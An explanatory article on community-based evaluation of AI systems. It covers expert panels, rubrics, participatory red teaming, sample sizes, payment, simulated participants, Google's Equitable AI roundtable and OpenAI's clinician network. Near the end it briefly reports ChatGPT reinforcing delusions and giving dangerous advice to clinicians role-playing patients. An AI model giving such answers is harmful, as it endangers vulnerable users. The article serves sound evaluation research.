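# Community-based evaluation of AI systems

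## What community-based evaluation is

Community-based evaluation is a way of evaluating an AI system in which outside experts or members of affected groups influence what the evaluators test or how they score it. These participants may be physicians, lawyers, teachers, blind people, speakers of a small language or residents of a district where a company wants to introduce its product. Companies, university researchers and civil-society organisations (non-profit bodies that work with or speak for a community) run such evaluations, often jointly. Inside a company, the responsible AI team, which works to find and reduce harm from the company's systems, should pass the findings to the product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build and ship the system).

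*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work by researchers at Microsoft, Canva and two American universities with three disability organisations. One represents people with vision impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third little people in the United States. Each organisation had already assembled a library of 400 captioned photographs to show how its members wished to appear. Blind Kenyans wanted braille displays to look right. They also wanted pictures to show blind students in school and at work, because many people in Kenya see little point in educating blind children who will struggle to find jobs.

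A leader from each organisation then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with common automatic measures. The most familiar of these, CLIPScore, measures how closely an image matches its text description. Its ranking of the images was almost unrelated to the leaders' rankings, with rank correlations of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.13 for the three organisations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that the researchers trained on the leaders' ratings, at most 300 per organisation, reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. These correlations are modest, and with so few images, the improvement over the best existing measure could be due to chance. CLIPScore's weak agreement with leaders from the groups depicted is harder to dismiss.

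### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but long answers and pictures need a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) developed rubrics with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The rubrics are used to judge AI-generated pictures of things such as a guide cane or a Keralan snake boat.

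Applying a rubric by hand takes time, so many evaluators use a model judge, an AI model that scores another model's outputs against the rubric. This makes it easy to repeat the test on each new version of a system. But as Johnson and colleagues point out, gaps in the judge's training data carry over into its scores. A judge trained mostly on Western pictures may misjudge non-Western food or customs.

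Agreement between raters is how often people, or people and a model judge, give the same score, corrected where possible for matches expected by chance. Even one person rating the same items twice seldom agrees perfectly with their earlier scores. When the leader for Kenyans with vision impairments rated images a second time, agreement with the first round was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This roughly limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a model judge.

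Johnson and colleagues divide measurement into three steps: defining the concept, turning the definition into an instrument, and applying the instrument. Most studies involve outsiders only in the last step, to rate outputs, after the researchers have settled the definition.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes expert red teaming from public red teaming. Expert red teaming is done by people who know how to attack a system or know its subject matter. In public red teaming, lay people look for failures that the professionals would not think of, for example in another language or culture. A user audit is similar to red teaming, and consists of an organised search by users for biased or harmful behaviour in a system.

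### Domain experts and experiential experts

An evaluation involving heart disease may need both a cardiologist and a patient who has lived with heart failure for ten years. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) call the cardiologist a domain expert, who has professional or scholarly knowledge of a field, and the patient an experiential expert, whose knowledge comes from living in a situation or belonging to a group. They compare this to designing an aeroplane, where passengers should judge cabin comfort and leave wing strength to structural engineers.

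Their evidence comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning on mobile phone records during the Covid-19 pandemic to decide who would receive cash aid. Privacy and development specialists had written about surveillance, consent and the risk that someone could identify individuals in the data, but people in rural villages worried about what a spouse, the household or the neighbours might learn. The researchers nearly missed this concern because their first interviews asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and many responded with blank stares. Villagers had a great deal to say once the interviewers used pictures and stories to explain what the records contain, and asked how people would feel if a husband or wife, the village or the government saw the records.

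The Togo study was about privacy, so its lesson applies to evaluating chatbots only by analogy. It does show two separate mistakes, leaving out one kind of expert and asking an expert the wrong question. Kahn and Kohli don't give either kind of expert priority, and they don't say who decides when the two kinds disagree.

### What "community" means

The word "community" has several meanings, and an evaluation's claims depend on which one its organisers have in mind. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, distinguishes a community of place, whose members live or work in the same area, from a community of interest, whose members share an identity, activity or concern and may live far apart. Johnson and colleagues use the word to mean people who share a cultural identity.

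*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) defines the community by country and language. The project, Samiksha, tested health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam with five Indian civil-society organisations and fifteen paid data workers. In *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023), the community is a standing group of partners from law, education and social justice who have advised Google since 2019. Most are domain experts on the groups concerned, though the organisers also wanted members with lived experience.

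*A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022) found that most projects reached their partner community through an existing organisation or meeting place. This is practical, but it favours people who already have an organisation or a place to meet.

Researchers disagree about how far one participant can speak for the rest. Johnson and colleagues treated each participant as an expert on their own experience, not as a representative of others. The study of disability images instead let a single leader's ratings stand for a whole organisation, because the leader had first built a consensus among members. The second approach gives cleaner data but depends entirely on the quality of the consultation, since *Data Justice in Practice* warns that communities are seldom unanimous and have inequalities of their own.

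### Four practices it resembles

Usability research studies whether users can operate a product and whether they like it. Community-based evaluation also includes people who never use the system, such as a tenant turned down by a landlord's screening software, and it covers dignity, privacy or fairness as well as convenience. In their briefings, product teams that come to the Google roundtable describe the failures they already know about, a practice that Smith-Loud and colleagues contrast with ordinary user research.

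Paid data labelling can involve the same task as community-based evaluation, in which a person sees an output and scores it, but the two differ in who sets the categories. On the large crowdsourcing platforms, the platform or its client sets the terms and decides what counts as an acceptable answer. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on labelling from 2020 to 2025, criticise the field for treating disagreement between people as technical noise, when it may carry information about how groups differ. Community-based evaluation can also be paid. Samiksha paid its data workers 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each answer they evaluated. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* cites a test from research on data work, under which scoring along dimensions that researchers have chosen does not count as participation.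 *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a study of annotation workshops run on feminist principles, similarly calls for participants to help select the data and draw up the labels. Samiksha's data workers meet this standard only partly, because they wrote health questions from their own lives but followed instructions that the research team had drafted after interviewing the civil-society organisations.

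Some websites let visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are combined into a ranking of which chatbots those visitors prefer overall, which can hide the preferences of a group with particular needs. The disability study found a similar problem with images. HPSv2, a measure built from large numbers of human comparisons, correlated with the three leaders' ratings at only 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17. The leaders also found it hard to choose between two pictures that were wrong in different ways, so the researchers asked them to score each picture instead.

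Outside safety evaluators are independent experts who test what a model can technically do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. These tests require no knowledge of any particular group or profession the system will serve. Safety testing and community-based evaluation overlap in red teaming, for example when a physician tries to coax dangerous advice out of a health chatbot.

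### What standard benchmarks miss

Schwartz and colleagues sort the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, including whether an answer is accurate or contains a stereotype. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, such as whether an AI assistant improves the quality of their work. Third-order effects are broader changes in society, such as what happens to whole categories of jobs.

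Benchmarks measure first-order effects, meaning what a model outputs. Most ask every system the same questions and take a single answer to each, with no further exchange. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, and test questions can leak into training data. Schwartz and colleagues see a more basic problem in that nobody uses the answers in a benchmark. In practice, people misread advice, rely on it too heavily, ignore it or act on it in circumstances that the test's designers never imagined. The health questions in Samiksha involved stigma, family pressure, myths and a shortage of local services, all of which are missing from an exam question on the same illness.

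*Reality Check* proposes that affected people and evaluators first agree on what to look for in a given setting. Red teaming and field testing follow, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions while evaluators record how they respond and what they do next. *Reality Check* is a position paper that argues from known weaknesses of benchmarks and reports no field test of its own. It acknowledges that this kind of evaluation is slower and more expensive, and that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal an effect on society.

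An evaluation can involve a community and still be first-order, meaning that it judges only a system's outputs. The disability leaders rated pictures, and Samiksha's data workers rated answers. Both projects improved the criteria for judging outputs, but neither followed what people did with them afterwards. An evaluator who wants to know about consequences has to observe how people use the system, regardless of who wrote the rubric.

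### Origins

Community-based evaluation grew partly out of participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s so that workers could help shape the computer systems they would have to use. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of participatory design as designing with people instead of on their behalf.

Another is health research. Smith-Loud and colleagues quote a 2010 definition from the *American Journal of Public Health* under which academics become part of the community and community members join the research team. *Queer In AI* (2023), a case study of a community-led organisation in AI, describes a range of such arrangements. In community-informed research, people contribute their experience to a study that others run. At the community-led end, researchers and community members share decisions, from the study's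 design to the resulting policy.

AI companies took up these ideas late. Google started its roundtable in 2019, and Groves and colleagues found little sign that companies regularly used the ideas when they interviewed people in and around the industry in 2022 and early 2023.

### A scale of influence

The usual scale for describing participants' power comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) arranged the practices of federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes on eight rungs. Arnstein called the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. People may hear and speak, and in placation they may also advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, amount to citizen power.

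Arnstein's examples of consultation still apply to AI evaluation. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked for a show of hands on whether residents favoured a health clinic, and called the result participation. In Denver, planners thought poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit services instead. Only the Denver consultation changed the plan. Arnstein also distrusted surveys in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds, since most did not know that free health insurance might have been an option. People who rate an AI system from a prepared list of faults are in much the same position.

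The ladder is a simplification, as its author said. It treats citizens and officials as two uniform groups, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Later practitioners settled on five levels. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2, 2019) attaches a promise to each level. Groves and colleagues report a version for data and AI, which is the source of the examples below for inform, consult and empower.

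| Level | What the organiser promises | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A company publishes a model card, a summary of a model's data, uses and limits |
| Consult | To listen, and to report what difference the input made | A company surveys or interviews users about their needs |
| Involve | To see that people's concerns show in the options | The Google roundtable comments on products month after month, without a veto |
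| Collaborate | To build people's advice into the decision as far as possible | In Samiksha, civil-society organisations help decide what the benchmark asks and how to score it |
| Empower | To carry out what people decide | A citizen-led board decides about a dataset and the technologies built with it |

Where a project belongs is often arguable. The roundtable's long relationship with product teams suggests "involve", but Arnstein would probably have classed a panel that can only advise as "placation". The labels may soon change. IAP2 (2026) put a revision out for comment. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, reports that the proposal then awaiting approval would stop counting "inform" as a level, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision.

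Community-based evaluation includes consultation if participants' answers change a test or a score, but it does not include publishing a model card. Critics call it participation washing to present consultation as shared influence when participants could change nothing.

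## Choosing the question, the method and the people

### What the answer can still change

An evaluation is worth running only if it might change someone's decision. Before inviting participants, the organisers should write down what the company needs to know, who will act on the answer and what that person can still change. It helps to imagine two opposite results. If the company would ship the same product either way, the evaluation would waste participants' time.

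How much outsiders can change an AI system depends on its stage of development. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, published by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, covers participation from before there is a product, when outsiders can still tell a company that a problem doesn't need AI. During development, they can help collect and label data or look for failures in a prototype. After release, a panel can review the harms that users report. The guidance criticises user research for often starting when the design is largely finished and substantive changes may no longer be possible.

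At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that domain experts should help define success for an AI tool, and decide how to measure it, before anyone builds the tool. Evaluators who leave these experts out can get misleading results.

Evaluators who choose the question that is easiest to answer may choose the wrong one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the workshop that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they heard that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued for choosing which risks to evaluate by their potential effect on vulnerable people and large groups,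 even where measurement is difficult.

Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research described ranking risks by multiplying how undesirable an event is by how likely it is. The two factors require different evidence. Members of an affected group can explain how bad it would be if a health chatbot revealed a pregnancy to a relative. To learn how often this happens, the company has to count cases in a suitable sample of conversations.

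The table compares five methods. A local benchmark takes its questions from the place or group concerned. The row for audits also covers red teaming. The cost rankings are rough and based on the labour each method needs.

| Method | Question it answers | Timing | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | What could go wrong, and what has the product team overlooked? | From the first concept onwards | Medium; few people, but a long commitment |
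| Rubric workshop | What makes an output good or harmful for this group? | Before anyone scores outputs | Medium; each new group needs its own sessions |
| Local benchmark | How well do different systems or versions handle this group's questions? | Once a model works, then at every new version | High to build, low to repeat |
| Audit | How does this system fail, and for whom? | Before release and after major changes | Medium to high; participants need time, pay and support |
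| Public reporting | Which faults appear in real use? | After release | Low per report, but staff must sort the reports |

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the National Academies workshop that cost strongly influences which assessments companies carry out. Public reporting is tempting because users do much of the work. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with the online marketplace eBay, describes feedback after release as a potentially cheap and representative way to monitor a system. It also found that existing feedback tools were often hard to discover, used unclear terms and were designed with little regard for what users gain by responding. Reports also come too late to prevent the first harm, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said at the workshop that a large volume of feedback makes unusual problems harder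 to identify.

Most projects need more than one method. Holstein recommended alternating between them, using interviews and field observation to identify what to measure and larger quantitative studies to check whether a local finding holds more widely.

### Whom to ask

In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) describes an August 2026 workshop on public feedback for AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The participants discussed several ways of reaching the public, each of which leaves some people out.

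Users are the most obvious choice. Dai opened the workshop with an analysis of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Such posts, like chat logs, come from people using a product in their own circumstances. But logs don't show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards, and they omit people who gave up on the product, never tried it or are affected only by someone else's use of it.

Paid study participants can answer follow-up questions, and researchers can give all of them the same task. In a talk, Serina Chang described a direct trade-off in which researchers gain control but lose natural behaviour. Many academic studies recruit through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. According to Dai, researchers typically promise at most 10 dollars an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. The workshop's participants were unsure how this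 affects who signs up. It may well exclude people who can't afford to work for that rate.

Recruitment platforms also have few members in some groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) wanted about 40 people per group to test an AI shopping assistant, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. In Nigeria, where Prolific had limited availability, they relied on participants to recruit others, which tends to produce a sample of people who know one another.

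A poll can include people who never use AI. At the Berkeley workshop, Emma Pierson showed poll results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that asked only its own users would miss this difference. But polls omit people who refuse to answer, and most respondents have never seen the system being evaluated. Dai trusts polls only for coarse judgements of public mood.

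Volunteers who report problems choose the subject themselves, so they can raise an issue that no researcher thought to ask about. To do this, they must notice the problem, know where to report it and have the time. Partnership on AI gives the example of a customer who uses a support chatbot without knowing that an AI system is making decisions about the case. That customer may complain about the company, but has no reason to report an AI fault.

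An organisation that speaks for a group can draw on many members' experience and may have more power to push back than any individual. But it leaves out non-members, and its leaders may play down disagreements among members. *DisaBench* (2026), a framework for finding disability-related harms in language models, drew on five one-hour online workshops with over 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Participants covered all major types of disability and came from several parts of the world, but an employee network is a poor way to reach disabled people without a job.

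The right group depends on the question. Partnership on AI advises looking beyond the average user to atypical ones, including people whom the law treats as criminals, such as gay people in countries that ban same-sex relationships. These users may face dangers that a typical user never does, so a company can't use their experiences alone to estimate how often the average user has trouble.

### How many people to ask

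If a fault occurs in 5% of a group's sessions with a chatbot, the chance that *n* independent sessions are all free of the fault is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 sessions this is just under 0.05, so 59 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A fault that occurs in 1% of sessions would require 299 sessions for the same chance.

These figures assume that sessions are independent and that participants recognise the fault. If a speech system always fails for 5% of speakers because of their accent, repeated sessions with the same speaker don't improve the chance of finding the fault. Ten people with six sessions each would have only a 40% chance of revealing it. If participants notice a fault half the time, the number of sessions needed rises from 59 to 119, which is a practical reason to recruit people who can recognise a wrong answer.

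Estimating how common a fault is takes a different calculation. In a random sample of 100 sessions, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about 10 percentage points when the true rate is near one half (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098). If 50 of the 100 sessions go wrong, the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. The margin is narrower for rare faults but still wide relative to their rate. Five failures in 100 sessions are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. Halving the margin takes four times as many sessions.

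Organisers can find faults faster by looking where they are most likely to occur, for example by inviting the people most at risk and encouraging them to try difficult requests. But the share of failed sessions then reflects whom the organisers invited and how hard the participants tried. To estimate how often a fault occurs, organisers need a random sample of people from the population that the claim is about, using the system as they normally would. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't replace random sampling, because the margin of error accounts only for chance variation, not for differences between those who volunteered and those who didn't.

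Evaluators need to recruit members of small groups deliberately. If a group makes up 10% of users, a random sample of 100 users will contain about ten of its members, and any estimate for the group could have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. The average over all 100 users could be high even if the system failed most of those ten. A company that wants to compare groups should draw a separate sample from each.

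An evaluation that finds no fault still provides limited evidence about how common the fault is. If the fault doesn't occur in any of 59 independent sessions, the company can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than about 5% of such sessions. In a product with a million sessions a week, a rate just under 5% would still mean nearly 50,000 failures a week.

### Pay, consent and protection

Partnership on AI's guidance identifies two common grievances among participants. Some feel they wasted their time because the company didn't use their advice, and others feel exploited because the company used it to improve its product and gave them nothing in return. Organisers can reduce both by agreeing in advance what participants will receive and when they will hear what the company did with their advice.

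The fee should cover preparation and follow-up as well as the session, and an organisation that recruits or consults its members needs money for staff time. Payment per item, which the Indian health benchmark Samiksha used, is easy to budget but can reward speed over careful thought. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) paid 38 dollars for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or 15 to 19 dollars an hour.

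Before they consent, participants should know what the company will record, whether it may train models on their conversations, who will see their names and whether they can stop without losing their fee. They should also know how much influence they will have, because someone willing to take part in a binding vote may not want to join a panel that can only advise.

Confidentiality terms are harder to get right. Partnership on AI warns companies that product details may leak even under a strong agreement, and that participants may speak out publicly if the company rejects their advice. But forbidding participants to discuss anything would defeat the purpose of inviting a community organisation, because its leader couldn't consult its members. A narrower agreement can protect unreleased product details until launch and leave participants free to consult agreed colleagues, describe their own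 experiences and criticise the process.

In some evaluations, people have to read insults about themselves. Kim and colleagues worked with 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities, which many Koreans look down on and call by a derogatory name, *jibangdae*. The participants tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. The recruitment notice warned of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers then screened applicants with a questionnaire on symptoms of trauma. They turned away seven who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling.

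The participants used their own experience of discrimination to devise ways of exposing bias. Some came away stressed or with a lower opinion of their group, but participation also gave people a stronger sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others. The study had 20 participants and no long-term follow-up, so it can't show how common or lasting either effect is. The screening may also exclude the people discrimination has hurt most. An organiser could offer them another role, such as reviewing the rubric without reading the outputs.

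### Simulated participants

All this takes time and money, and several start-ups now sell answers from language models as a replacement for human participants. In the simplest version, a model receives a description, such as "a blind woman aged 40", and answers as that person. A digital twin imitates a particular individual, using an interview or earlier survey answers. As with a model judge, the obvious risk is that gaps in the training data carry over into the answers.

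*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of four models from 2023 with those of 3,200 Americans, who earned 12 dollars an hour. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then checked which of the two sets the models' answers resembled more.

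For several groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to its members' own answers. On the question of what life is like for a person with impaired vision, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration in this role, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The paper attributes such answers to training data, because online text seldom states who wrote it, and text that names a group often comes from people outside it. It compares the result to the old practice of studying blindness by blindfolding sighted people.

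The models' answers also varied less than people's, which the paper calls flattening. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, so minority views within a group tend to disappear. GPT-4's answers about being non-binary focused on other people ignoring one's pronouns, while non-binary participants described disagreements over who counts as non-binary and which pronouns to use. Raising the setting that controls randomness made the answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's. The problem of imitation didn't appear in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

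Digital twins were supposed to solve this by adding detail about real individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, twins scored 0.748. A model given only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people. They also gave answers more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, so a company that used twins to gauge opinion of its AI product could get an answer that is too favourable.

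Seshadri and colleagues tested simulation in a setting closer to product evaluation. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked an AI agent, GPT-4o, to handle shopping tasks such as returns, and a simulated customer made the same requests. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with the simulated customer differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the difference was as large for Indians as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than real ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but the problem doesn't depend on how good the agent is, because testing with a single simulated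 customer can't show that an agent serves some customers worse than others.

Two smaller comparisons had similar results. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that simulated participants in user research produced misleading clicks and explanations for them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated evaluation with real people and got very different results, partly because people settle for a good enough answer.

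Defenders of simulation reply that researchers have tried only a fraction of the available methods. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) agree that demographic labels invite stereotypes and recommend richer material, such as long interviews. They cite a study that used interviews to build simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. In another study they cite, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across a large set of experiments, after adjustment for measurement error.

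These results are impressive, but they don't measure what a community evaluation usually needs. Predicting an average effect doesn't require knowing how a minority differs from the average. The 85% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model with no personal information did almost as well as a full twin in the study by Peng and colleagues. Those twins were built from questionnaires, so interviews may still prove better. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models reproduced 77% of the main effects in published experiments overall, but only 42% in those on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

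Hullman and colleagues consider statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with real ones, a sounder use of simulations. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while simulations of the same people average 4.0, which is 0.6 too high. If simulations of 2,000 other people from the same population average 4.1, subtracting the error gives an estimate of 3.5. The correction removes the average bias, but the simulations make the estimate more precise only if they also predict which individuals will give higher or lower ratings.

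So far, LLM digital twins have seldom made up for missing human participants. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins could make up for a 10% shortfall from the planned number of participants in 12 behavioural studies. The twins couldn't do so in any of the studies, across 500 repetitions of each. In a further test designed to favour the twins, newer models including GPT-5.4 reduced statistical uncertainty, measured as variance, by at most 6.9%. Later models may do better, but a company that wants to rely on twins should first test them against real members of the group they represent.

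The two sides disagree less about using simulation to prepare a study. Anthis and colleagues recommend it for pilot and exploratory studies, and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept that it may supplement human participants or spare them distressing material. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated people from different demographic groups to test draft questions and examines the model's reasoning for signs that a question means different things to different groups. Researchers can rewrite the question before real participants answer it.

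## Standing panels of outside experts

A standing panel is a group of outsiders who advise a company repeatedly, often for years. Its members get to know the company and can ask what happened to their earlier advice. The company can bring them new questions without recruiting again.

### Google's roundtable

Google started the Equitable AI Research Roundtable in 2019. In Google's *What made me want to fight for fair AI*, a strategist hired to put the company's AI principles into practice recalls launching it with the researcher Jamila Smith-Loud and a group of outside experts. The first members worked on education, law, economic development, health, criminal justice and disability. Most were professors or research directors at non-profit organisations.

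The organisers, researchers at Google, picked fields that AI increasingly affected but that AI research had neglected. According to Smith-Loud and colleagues, the organisers wanted a group that covered many subjects, worked on fairness in practice and knew how to analyse evidence. These criteria favour people who can support a concern with research. The organisers also valued lived experience, but someone who knew a harm only from suffering it would have struggled to qualify.

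Google agreed to pay members fairly for their time and expertise and to keep their pay in line with market rates, though it has not published the amounts. It also agreed not to decide on its own what the member organisations should gain from the partnership.

In the first year the roundtable discussed broad subjects, such as racial equity in big data, human rights and the documentation of datasets. Both sides then wanted to talk about specific technologies, and product teams began bringing their own work.

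A session starts when a product team asks the organisers for help. The team may want to know which harms to fix first, or how a planned use could affect different groups. The organisers help the team prepare a presentation and write discussion questions. At the meeting, the team explains the product, shows real examples of its behaviour and describes the failures it has already found. The panel members discuss who could be hurt and how, look for further failures and suggest changes. Afterwards, the organisers, members and team receive the notes. Follow-up meetings clarify what the members meant, and some produce adversarial test data, which are inputs chosen because the model is likely to handle them badly.

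Showing the panel the known failures keeps it from using its meeting to list faults the engineers could have listed themselves. The roundtable's members don't seem to have let such lists confine them. A team building a system that generates pictures from written descriptions brought its own list of uses and harms. It wanted the members to confirm that it had found the right harms, judged their severity correctly and identified the groups most at risk. Before they would confirm anything, the members explained the harms that marginalised groups already face, and how these reappear in AI systems for healthcare, hiring, surveillance and the courts. The severity of a harm depends partly on this background. For instance, a picture that associates an ethnic group with crime may do more damage where the police already treat that group with suspicion.

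The other well-described case concerned demographic estimation, which means inferring people's race, gender or other characteristics from data about them. Several teams wanted to check whether their products worked equally well for different groups, so they needed to know who belonged to which group. They asked the roundtable to validate their estimation methods. The members' main concern, which a more accurate method wouldn't have addressed, was whether people could trust a large technology company to collect and keep such data at all, given how others had misused it in the past.

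The members had a good point, but the teams' problem was also real, because a company that knows nothing about its users' backgrounds may never notice that a product fails one group more than others. To help the teams, the advice would have to include an alternative, such as testing with paid volunteers who describe their own backgrounds. Smith-Loud and colleagues don't report what the teams did next, and they acknowledge that such reframing sometimes exposed gaps that needed more time and knowledge to address.

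### What the roundtable changed

The roundtable had no veto over products and no formal place in Google's AI governance, although governance staff referred teams to it. Its most tangible early output was a worksheet for employees who wanted coaching on equitable AI development. The organisers also aimed to turn each discussion into written guidance for the team concerned on what to change, test or avoid. Smith-Loud and colleagues list changes that teams could make after a session, such as using more diverse data, adding user controls or dropping a problematic use. They don't link any of these changes to a named product or compare a product before and after the advice.

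The evidence has other weaknesses. The 2023 paper is a reflection by the organisers and several members on their own work, and it describes the expected outputs as "ill-defined". It gives the frequency of meetings as monthly in one place and "bi-monthly" in another, which can mean twice a month or every two months. Meetings were quarterly during the year the worksheet was produced. Some of these differences may reflect a shift in schedule, but the number of sessions over four years is still unknown, as is the number that led to any change.

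Google Research still presented the roundtable as part of its work in March 2023. It is unclear whether it has met in recent years.

### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI has a much larger panel with more specific tasks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on mental health in the months before October 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages or analysed the model's answers in detail. Others rated answers for safety or commented on the general approach.

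OpenAI released the resulting update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. It had trained the model to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this. OpenAI also added emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This may matter more than the update itself because the tests apply to every later model.

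Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 answers, comparing the new model's with those of earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated the change in real conversations.

| Subject | Answers graded by clinicians | Drop in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in automatic tests, previous GPT-5 and update | Estimated drop in substandard answers in real use |
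|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% | About 80% |

OpenAI's headline claim, a reduction of 65% to 80%, comes from the last column. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The clinicians graded difficult conversations against a baseline of the older GPT-4o, whereas the headline figure compares two versions of GPT-5 in everyday use. Even so, a 39% drop leaves 61 undesired answers for every 100 that GPT-4o gave.

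OpenAI had reason to test difficult conversations separately, because they are rare in ordinary use. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of 900 million is about 1.35 million.

Outside tests since then have had mixed results. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, citing the *Guardian*, describes a study by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK that became public some weeks after the update. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients with various conditions, and the free version of ChatGPT sometimes gave them dangerous advice. Role-play by two people can prove that a fault exists but can't measure how common it is.

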